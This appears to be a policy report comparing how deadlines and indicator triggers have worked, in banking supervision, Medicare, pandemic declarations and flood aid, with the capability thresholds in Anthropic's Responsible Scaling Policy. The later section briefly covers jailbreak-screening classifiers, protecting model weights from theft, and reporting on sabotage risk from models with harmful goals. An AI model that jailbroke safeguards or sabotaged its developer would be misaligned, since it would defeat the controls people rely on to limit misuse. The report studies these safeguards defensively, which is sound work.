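The European Union has postponed duties under its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk. The law's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026, with another year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier of the two original dates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

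The duties were delayed because companies needed technical standards to show them how to comply, and European standards organizations had not finished writing them. The European Commission first proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which gave companies something definite to plan for. The drawback is that the standards could be late again.

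The effect on preparation is harder to measure than for REAL ID, because no comparable figures show how many companies were ready before and after. The delay gives companies that had begun work more time to do it properly. But the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, so for eight months companies had good reason to think the August date would not hold. Those that stopped preparing were right that it would move, and those that paid to be ready in August 2026 got no legal benefit from being early. Companies may therefore doubt the new dates as they approach, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott describe.

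No one has to enforce a natural deadline. On 1 January 2000, an unrepaired program failed whether or not anyone wanted to punish its owner. Even if most companies are unprepared a month before the date, each still has the same reason to protect its own systems, and perhaps a stronger one if it expects its suppliers to fail. A legislature, however, is more likely to postpone a deadline it has set when many companies are unprepared, so each company has less reason to prepare.

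Dates that people choose have the advantage that they can allow time for mistakes, as OMB did by moving its interim date to March 1999, and can change with the evidence, as the post-quantum dates have. An agency that ignored OMB's interim date would still soon face the natural deadline behind it. AI has no known natural deadline, so people have to choose any date for AI safeguards, including the February 2025 summit by which developers had promised to publish safety frameworks. The force of such a date depends on whether the people who set it are willing to act when many of those it binds are not ready.

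### Which deadlines people remember

Famous deadlines are a poor sample of all deadlines, because people tend to remember the ones that were met. In May 1998, while federal agencies were repairing their computers for the year 2000, President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure such as power, banking and telecommunications. According to GAO's review of the Year 2000 program, the directive gave the country five years to become able to protect these systems. In 2003, when the five years ended, GAO added protecting these systems' computers to its list of high-risk government problems. The government had missed its deadline on a problem related to Year 2000, but few people cite this when they discuss whether deadlines work.

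The bias can also run the other way. People can remember a deadline that worked as a panic, because preventing a disaster leaves little to see. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K, and more than 100 referred to it either as an unfounded scare or as the cause of a temporary boom in equipment spending.

A fairer test would start with a complete list of deadlines, such as every dated duty in one country's laws, and count how many were met on time. The 24 federal agencies are a small version of this test, because nobody selected them for their success. They all had the same interim deadline of March 1999, a fixed final date, regular public reporting and a president who had told agency heads to give the work the highest priority. Only 13 of the 24 agencies (54 percent) fully met the interim deadline.

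## The record of laws and emergency systems triggered by an indicator

Some laws and emergency plans require officials to act when an indicator, such as a bank's capital or the forecast height of a river, reaches a stated level, rather than on a set date. These rules are the closest precedents for capability thresholds, and their results vary widely. One US law has triggered a formal warning in sixteen of the past twenty years but almost no response. In Bangladesh, a flood forecast triggered cash payments that reached more than 11,000 households within three days.

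### Prompt corrective action for banks

When a US bank fails, a federal insurance fund repays its depositors, generally up to $250,000 each. After a wave of failures in the 1980s, critics blamed regulators for acting too late and too gently. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, which links regulators' duties to a bank's capital. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before the insurance fund has to.

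The rule sorts banks into five categories, and GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the levels in force at the time. "Tier 1" capital is the most reliable kind, and risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, as a share of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|
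| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% of all assets or less | | |

A bank must pass all three tests to count as well or adequately capitalized. A fast-growing bank with ratios of 9, 6 and 3.5 percent is therefore undercapitalized. Banks report their figures every quarter, and regulators use them to classify the banks. An undercapitalized bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. Restrictions tighten as capital falls, and regulators generally must close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days.

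The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. The other 299 did not fail, but only 30 of them had recovered by the end of the period. Another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the regulators' list of problem banks, and 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. A further 25 banks failed without first becoming undercapitalized.

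The process also did little to reduce losses when banks failed. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets for failed banks that had gone through it and 29.1 percent for those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' finances, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The main problem was that capital is a lagging indicator. Borrowers stop paying first, and capital falls later, when the bank records the losses. Nearly half of the failures came after two or fewer quarters of undercapitalization, so the trigger often gave six months' warning or less. Of the 270 banks that went through the process and failed, 40 percent were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when it began. GAO found that other indicators, such as unpaid loans and a shortage of easily sold assets, gave warning one to two years ahead.

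GAO looked at 252 banks that failed from 2008 onward and found that regulators had put 82.5 percent of them on a watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But the listing allowed regulators to act but did not require it, and the signal they could not ignore often came late. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. The share fell to about 22 percent for later failures.

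The audit probably understates what the rule achieved. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid triggering mandatory action. A bank that stayed healthy for this reason would not appear among the 569. The rule also helped state regulators resist pressure to delay closing banks. The 90-day period gave potential buyers time to examine a failing bank's books, which FDIC staff said brought higher bids. The inspectors general of the banking agencies concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, and attributed its limited effect to its reliance on capital and the sudden downturn (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

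So a threshold can change behavior well before anyone crosses it, if people expect crossing it to have unpleasant consequences. But people will prepare for whatever the indicator measures, and a bank with plenty of capital can still be in danger.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was one such bank. At the end of 2022, its parent company had a main capital ratio of 12 percent, higher than the average for banks of similar size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Federal Financial Analytics (2023), a consultancy, points out that SVB, Silvergate and Signature, which all collapsed in March 2023, were "well" capitalized until just before they collapsed.

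SVB had taken in large deposits from technology companies while interest rates were low and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost market value. Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so most of these losses did not reduce SVB's reported capital. Bonds carried this way made up about 46 percent of its assets in March 2022, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

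On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, almost three times the bank's capital. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. It went from well capitalized to closed in two days, so no version of the capital trigger would have left regulators time to act.

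Again, supervisors had seen the problems. Federal Reserve examiners raised concerns about SVB's liquidity, its ability to pay out cash on demand, as early as 2018, but the Federal Reserve did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022. By the end of that year, the company had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. An informal enforcement action that the Federal Reserve began in July 2022 was still unfinished when SVB failed. At Signature, the FDIC first recommended liquidity improvements in 2018 and issued an enforcement action one day before the bank closed.

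A threshold based on size may have made matters worse. US banking groups come under stricter supervision when their assets reach $100 billion, and SVB's parent moved into this category in February 2021. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure describes a "cliff effect", in which the company went abruptly from light supervision to heavy. The supervisory plans and much of the staffing for the new team came only after the move. One reason, according to interviews for the review, was that senior officials did not want supervisors to "pull forward" the stricter requirements while the company was still below the threshold. AI developers could similarly treat a capability threshold as permission to do nothing until a model reaches it.

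GAO has recommended since 2011 that regulators or Congress add triggers based on other signs of trouble, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated lending and poor management. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, had already directed the Federal Reserve to write early-intervention rules for large banking companies based on forward-looking measures. The Federal Reserve proposed such rules in 2012 but never finished them. According to GAO, Congress had not acted on the recommendation by February 2026, and in August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures for moving from criticism to enforcement.

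There are reasonable objections to adding triggers. FDIC officials told GAO that the factors behind past banking crises might not matter in the next one. A more sensitive trigger would also catch more healthy banks, which would then pay for unnecessary measures. Others doubt that indicators were the main problem. In Senate testimony, Kupiec (2023) criticized the Federal Reserve's "lack of zeal" and said there was no evidence that the FDIC, which had backup authority, had pushed back. Both explanations fit SVB. Supervisors already had good indicators and did little with them, so a better one would have helped only if they had been obliged to respond to it.

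### The Medicare funding warning

A 2003 law shows what can happen when a trigger comes early enough but requires little action. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, gets some of its money from dedicated sources such as payroll taxes and premiums, and most of the rest from general revenue. Each year, its trustees, who include cabinet members, forecast the share of spending that general revenue will cover. They must issue a formal finding if they expect this share to exceed 45 percent in the current fiscal year or any of the next six, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022). For example, if Medicare were due to spend $1,000 billion in one of those years and dedicated sources would cover $540 billion, the share would be 46 percent.

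Two such findings in a row trigger a "Medicare funding warning." The president then has 15 days after submitting the next budget to send Congress a bill that responds to the warning, and Congress must consider the bill under expedited procedures.

The trustees issued warnings every year from 2007 to 2013 and resumed in 2018. AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans, reports that the 2026 warning was the ninth in a row. President Bush sent Congress a bill in 2008 in response to the first warning. As of April 2022, no president had sent another, and Congress had not passed any law in response to a warning.

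This trigger avoids the main fault of the bank rule. It uses forecasts up to six years ahead, and the threshold is exactly 45 percent, so nobody seriously disputes whether a forecast exceeds it. It fails because the president and Congress can ignore it without penalty. The president has to propose something and Congress has to consider it, but no spending stops and no tax rises if they don't. Higher taxes or lower benefits would be unpopular at once, while the savings would come later. This familiar problem of time inconsistency gives each government reason to leave the matter to the next.

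Doubts about the indicator probably make it easier to ignore, because a politician who thinks it measures the wrong thing has a respectable reason to do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2018) notes that supporters think the test forces fiscal responsibility, while critics would prefer a measure such as Medicare's share of all federal spending. Congress could get below the 45 percent threshold by raising premiums, without making the program cheaper.

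Medicare's hospital insurance has a separate trust fund, and the 2026 trustees' report projects that in 2033 the money coming in will cover only 89 percent of costs. AARP notes that Congress has never let this fund become insolvent. Congress disregards the funding warning but has repeatedly acted to prevent insolvency, most likely because hospitals would otherwise not be paid in full. Unlike the warning, insolvency would do harm by itself, without anyone having to impose a penalty. This is not simply a case of a deadline succeeding where a threshold failed, because the insolvency date is only a forecast and has moved many times.

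### The pandemic phases of 2009

In other cases, people agree on the facts but not on what the trigger means. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a scale of influenza pandemic phases in 1999. It revised the scale in 2005 and again in April 2009, just as the H1N1 "swine flu" virus was emerging. WHO (2009) describes six phases "based upon observable phenomena." Phases 1 to 3 were for preparation, and phases 4 to 6 signaled a need to respond.

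The test for phase 6, a full pandemic, was geographic spread. According to Medical Xpress (2013), it required community-level outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and in a second region. WHO's director-general declared phase 6 on 11 June 2009. The virus had clearly met this test, but most cases were mild.

Critics accused WHO of making the declaration possible by removing references to severity from its guidelines in April. WHO denied this, as Intellectual Property Watch (2010) reported during an independent review of the agency's response. *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza*, from the European Union's disease agency (ECDC), summarizes the researcher Peter Doshi's finding that none of the guidelines from 1999, 2005 or 2009 contained what could be called a formal definition of a pandemic, and that the phases did not track how ill people became.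 WHO was following its written test, but many people had assumed that a pandemic meant a severe disease, and the guidelines did not clearly correct that assumption.

The wording mattered because several European countries, including the United Kingdom, had signed advance contracts to buy vaccine that a phase 6 declaration would activate. The arrangement was in some ways well designed, since the buyers had agreed on the product and the supplier before the emergency. But the trigger measured how far a virus had spread, while the value of the vaccine also depended on how dangerous the virus was. Some governments later tried to cancel orders or resell doses.

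*WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed* (Cheng, 2011) reports that the review committee called the definition and phases "needlessly complex" in its draft report. In its May 2011 final report, the committee faulted WHO for "inadequately dispelling confusion" about the definition but did not conclude that WHO had been wrong to respond. The draft warned that tens of millions of people could die in a severe outbreak.

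WHO has changed the rules twice since then. In 2013, it reduced the six phases to four and defined a pandemic as a "period of global spread of human influenza caused by a new subtype." The new definition was simpler but still did not mention severity. WHO also advised countries to act on their own risk assessments, which weakened the link between the global phase and any particular response.

In September 2025, amendments to the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on outbreaks, created a category called the "pandemic emergency." The director-general can declare one if a communicable disease has done, or is at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely among countries, overwhelming health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The disease must also require closer international coordination.

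The new test addresses two weaknesses of the old one by including severity and letting WHO act on a forecast. But it is less precise. Anyone could check whether two regions had outbreaks, while experts can disagree about what counts as a "high risk" of "substantial" disruption, and governments that would rather not act can cite that disagreement. AI policymakers face the same choice between a precise test score and a vaguer description that covers the real danger better.

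### Cash before a flood

The best results come from *anticipatory action*, in which aid agencies act on a disaster forecast instead of waiting for the damage. They agree beforehand on a trigger, a plan and a source of money. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one such system, which the United Nations tested during the 2020 monsoon floods along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh.

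The system had two triggers, both based on forecasts for one measuring station:

- **Readiness.** Forecasters had to see a more than 50 percent chance, about ten days ahead, that the river would exceed a flow normally reached once in five years, and stay above it for three days. This happened on 4 July. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, then chose the areas to help and began phoning households to check their details.
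- **Activation.** The forecast water level, about five days ahead, had to be at least 0.85 meters above the government's danger level of 19.5 meters. This happened on 11 July and committed the agency to paying.

More than half of the payments went out on 14 July, three days after activation and three days before the forecast peak at the station. The 23,434 households each received 4,500 taka (about $53), roughly what they would spend on food in two weeks. The money came from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund. Anticipation Hub, a network of organizations that work on anticipatory action, says this was the fastest transfer in the fund's history. In the 2019 floods, the fund's cash reached people about 100 days after the peak.

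The agency could not randomly choose who got the money in an emergency, but its payment method produced a comparison group. To save time, it paid only through the mobile-money company bKash, which excluded households without a working bKash account. About three months later, Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households selected for payment and 2,235 excluded ones, mostly in the same villages.

The money helped modestly in many ways. About 59 percent of the households selected for payment had done something to prepare for the flood, compared with 53 percent of the others. The selected households were also more likely to have moved their animals to safety (21 versus 17 percent) and lost somewhat less livestock. Three months later, 84 percent of them said their children had eaten at least three meals the day before, compared with 80 percent of the others. The largest difference came from a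 smaller survey in December, in which people recalled the flood itself. About 11 percent of the selected households said that somebody had gone a whole day without eating, compared with about 29 percent of the others.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because people with working accounts had slightly more schooling and may have differed in other ways the survey did not measure. By December, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in the paid households were eating better.

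More importantly, the study compared early cash with no cash, not with the same amount paid soon after the flood, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from acting on a forecast. Pople and colleagues found hints that each extra day of warning improved children's meals and life satisfaction, but neither result held up after they allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested, and they call the finding exploratory. The speed of the payments is better evidence for the trigger, which got an aid system to pay in days when the same fund had taken months the year before.

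False alarms matter less here than in most such systems because poor households still receive money, which they mostly spend on food. Even if payments made without a flood did no good, a forecast that was right 80 percent of the time would deliver 80 percent of the benefit per payment of a perfect forecast. Bangladesh also has unusually good river forecasts after decades of investment. Pople and colleagues caution that the benefits would shrink where forecasts are worse, and that nobody yet knows how accurate a forecast must be to make early payment better than a fast response after the disaster. Their study covers only one flood, which did occur, so it doesn't show how often the triggers would misfire over many years.

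The wider evidence is limited. *Effects of anticipatory humanitarian cash assistance to households* (Kovalevski, 2023) describes the Bangladesh Red Crescent's payments of the same size to nearly 3,800 households before the 2020 peak. Pople and colleagues cite a 2025 study of payments to Mongolian herders before a harsh winter, as well as two earlier studies in Bangladesh and Mongolia that are less reliable because they had small samples and poorly matched comparison groups. They also cite a 2020 review that found little rigorous evidence on whether anticipatory aid works.

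### Why the flood trigger worked better

The four systems differ in how much warning they give and in what people have ready when it comes.

| System | Warning before the harm | Money and authority in place | Required response | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital rule | Often six months or less, and none for SVB | Yes | A recovery plan, then closure within 90 days | Large until capital falls, then small |
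| Medicare funding warning | Up to six years | No | A bill of the president's choosing | Almost complete |
| Pandemic phases in 2009 | Varied by country | Yes, where governments had vaccine contracts | Varied by country | Small for the contracts, large for most other measures |
| Flood cash in Bangladesh | About five to ten days | Yes | A fixed payment to households in forecast flood areas | Very small |

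How well a trigger worked depended on whether its warning was longer than the lead time. A long warning was not enough by itself, since the least effective trigger gave the longest one. Five days was enough in Bangladesh because the remaining work took only three. The Medicare trigger gives years of warning, but Congress has not decided how to use that time, so it has to start from nothing each time to find an acceptable policy.

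The readiness trigger in Bangladesh is worth copying. It came a week before the activation trigger, relied on weaker evidence, and started only inexpensive, reversible work. If the forecast had improved, the agency would have wasted only the time spent on some phone calls. At SVB, by contrast, officials discouraged preparation before the bank crossed the threshold, and the new supervisory team had to catch up afterward. An AI policy could use the same two steps, but a slow safeguard would need a readiness trigger months or years ahead, and AI capability tests would have to be good enough to provide that much warning.

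The people involved in the flood system also wanted it to work. The World Food Programme exists to deliver aid, the households wanted the money, and nobody lost by admitting that the river was rising. Bank managers may prefer to hide losses, and politicians lose votes by cutting benefits or raising taxes. An AI developer that has to delay a profitable model is more like those managers and politicians. Removing discretion is easy when nobody wants to use it, so the Bangladesh result may be weaker evidence about binding a reluctant company than its success suggests.

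Floods also have the advantage of recurring. Forecasters can check their predictions against the river every year, and planners know from the monsoon season roughly when they must be ready. The triggers released a response that people had spent years building. The forecasting models, the emergency fund, the lists of poor households and the mobile-money network all existed before the river began to rise in 2020.

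## How AI companies behaved as their models neared capability thresholds

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its models have since come close to several of the policy's thresholds, and in November 2026 it said it had met one. By Anthropic's account, the thresholds got its staff to build a difficult safeguard but did little to persuade other companies and governments to act.

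### What Anthropic hoped thresholds would do

The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly blank and planned to define them once it knew more about such models. If a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, the company was supposed to pause.

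When Anthropic published the third version of the policy, it said it had hoped the policy would make safeguards a condition of training and launching its own new models (Anthropic, 2026). It had also hoped other developers would adopt similar policies, which might later become industry standards or laws. When a model crossed an important threshold, Anthropic planned to apply the safeguards itself and use its test results to urge rivals and governments to do the same. It expected to need their help because no single company could easily stop a hostile state from misusing its models.

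### The safeguard that got built

The policy worked best for biological misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described its planned ASL-3 protections on its policy page. They included limits on who could use a model without the standard safeguards, *classifiers* (smaller AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), further monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for quickly fixing *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting around safeguards). Anthropic activated ASL-3 seven months later, in May 2025.

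Holden Karnofsky led the work on the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the classifiers as requiring work from many people. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep their running costs low. Other staff dealt with complaints about blocked requests and decided which customers should be exempt. Companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of these people were busy with other work and had their own views of what was dangerous. The policy made it clear to all of them that the company had already decided to use the classifiers, and a senior officer followed up across departments.

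Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak without something like the RSP, though he is unsure that the goal deserved so much effort. This is good evidence that a threshold can mobilize one organization, although it comes from an insider and there is no comparable company without a policy. It is less clear how much protection the work provided. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that anyone could still jailbreak any leading model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay a serious weapons project. Habryka said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

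Results on security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal. But employees disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically skilled colleagues with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. It argued that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. That may be right, but Anthropic still settled the disagreement by narrowing the requirement shortly before it had to meet it.

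Anthropic had already revised other parts of the policy. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the October 2024 version dropped the sixfold safety margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to say how large a margin should be. It also turned a threshold for models that can operate and copy themselves unaided into a "checkpoint" that called for more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had run one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six so that staff could do better work. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and it also tightened the policy in places by adding new thresholds.

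### Why the next level did not work

ASL-4 did not produce the same urgency. Staff generally understood that it would require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such security in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it nearly to a halt. The research organization RAND had described the highest security level it defined, meant to withstand the most capable states, as "currently not possible."

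The warning time was therefore shorter than the lead time, so Anthropic would eventually have to pause or break its promise. Its staff did neither at that point. According to Karnofsky, they could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that regulation or slow progress would give them more time. This behavior fits O'Donoghue and Rabin's finding that people may be more likely to put off ambitious tasks, but it also fits the simpler explanation that nobody knew how to do the work.

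Karnofsky concludes that a company should set goals that are ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak goal turned out to be both. The ASL-4 goals came from asking what would make the risk low, without asking whether the company could achieve it. But replacing an impossible safeguard with an achievable one may get more work done and still leave the model unsafe, because the danger does not depend on what a company can achieve.

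### Why the thresholds did not persuade others

Anthropic had expected its models to cross capability thresholds clearly enough that it could show governments it had happened. Instead, they entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity." Its tests were inconclusive, so it could no longer make a strong case that the biological risk was low, but it also lacked strong evidence that the risk was high. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for the evidence to convince governments.

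Anthropic acknowledges that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for others to act. This resembles Barrett's model, where countries cooperate to avoid a known danger point but not an uncertain one. Anthropic also says that governments moved slowly and gave more priority to competitiveness and growth, and that action on safety was not happening on its own as models crossed thresholds.

Even a clear crossing might not have been enough. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He does not think developers are in a prisoners' dilemma, in which all would prefer a joint slowdown. If he is right, better tests would do little to bring those companies into an agreement, and somebody would have to penalize them for carrying on.

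Other companies copied parts of what Anthropic did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and some developers built classifiers against biological misuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives one explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is that new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. This mechanism relies on competition for staff and does not require anyone to agree that a model has become dangerous. It probably works better for inexpensive practices than for ones that would make a company fall behind its competitors.

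### The incentive not to declare a crossing

Under a strict policy, a company that says its model has crossed a threshold has to pause while its rivals continue. If it decides the model falls just short, it can carry on, and if the evidence is ambiguous, outsiders will have trouble proving it wrong. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but as an insider under that pressure, he may not be the best judge.

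This became most pressing with Anthropic's thresholds for AI research, because a model that can speed up AI research could shorten the time available for every other safeguard. The lower of the two thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but added that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 of its policy removed that threshold.

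The timing looks bad, but Karnofsky says that he first pushed for the new version in February 2025, a year earlier. Anthropic had also promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newer models without waiting for a crossing, which partly made up for the uncertainty. Still, it kept changing the definition as its models got closer:

| When | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models that can significantly advance AI development |
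| March 2025 | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | One level: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| April 2026 | The same level, with a clarification that it means the overall rate of progress and not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI |

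Like the readiness trigger in Bangladesh, the lower threshold came before the greatest danger and called for a smaller response. A developer at that level had to explain the main risks of a model with harmful goals and how the developer had reduced them. The July 2026 policy suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier thresholds again.

### What version 3 changed

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compare the new policy with the old one. The main changes were these:

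| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | The company implied it would pause, subject to an escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Security against state-backed theft | Expected of Anthropic at a higher level, but never fully defined | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in place | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better |
| Future safeguards | Due when a model reached a threshold | Public goals, many with target dates |
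| Risk assessment | Tied mainly to tests of particular models | A report on all the main risks every three to six months |

Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead and is about to develop a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading rivals can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both conditions require Anthropic to know a lot about its rivals. Karnofsky describes these promises as signals of intention and says they do not solve the coordination problem.

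The new policy relies more on dates. The first roadmap, from February 2026, set a target of 1 January 2027 for developing an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders paid for reporting them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had also launched its planned research projects on unusually strong security by April. The October roadmap set a target of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

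These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about whether dates work better than thresholds, because Anthropic chose goals it expected to reach, set the deadlines and judged the results. It can also change the roadmap, although it says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews will be enough to keep people working, but he admits that this is a weaker incentive than the possibility of having to stop training models.

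### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky argues that people should judge the new policy on its merits. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the RSP, and both earlier versions had escape clauses. According to Williams and Freund, the first version's clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky never expected a voluntary policy to lead to a long pause. He thinks pausing alone would probably look like crying wolf and help rivals raise money and recruit, though he can imagine circumstances in which it would be right. He also prefers revising the policy openly to invoking the escape clause at the last minute, because a last-minute exemption would teach other companies that they could drop a promise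 as soon as it became inconvenient.

Habryka objects that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment when the condition for pausing is met. He says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and that several dismissed his warning that Anthropic would never be secure against state attackers. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise. He disputes that the company can revise the policy at any time, saying that this revision took a year of effort.

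Karnofsky and Habryka disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Karnofsky's best argument is that a unilateral pause would be a bad choice once a model reached the threshold. Habryka could accept this and reply that it is why nobody should have relied on the promise to pause. Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example also involves a promise that would be a bad choice to keep when the time came. A year of internal debate makes a promise harder to change, but it does not give anyone outside the company the power to enforce it.

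Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3 but became more positive. They see three options for a company in Anthropic's position: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly and report more. They prefer the third. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. One suggestion directly relevant to mobilization is that the company could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, a promise it could keep whatever its rivals did.

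### A crossing declared in November 2026

Nine months after dropping its implied promise to pause, Anthropic declared that it had met the AI research threshold. To meet it under the July 2026 policy, either Anthropic's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if improvements in computing power and methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, a doubled rate would achieve two years' improvement, a factor of 81, in one year.

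*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces Anthropic's declaration that it had met a capability threshold through the documents the company filed before going public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and its amended filing said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

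Outside evaluators had come close to the same conclusion. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential data, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner reports that METR used the company's private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the required doubling, and that most of the researchers involved leaned toward the view that the threshold had not been crossed at that point. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads the published findings as showing that the threshold had already been crossed. Readers have trouble settling the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the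 evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Karnofsky had predicted that honest assessments would be easier once they no longer triggered drastic consequences. The November declaration fits, since Anthropic acted on a forecast when it could have waited for clearer data. But there are other explanations. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and investors can sue a company over misleading statements in this kind of filing. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. A legal duty to investors may have prompted the disclosure as much as the safety policy did.

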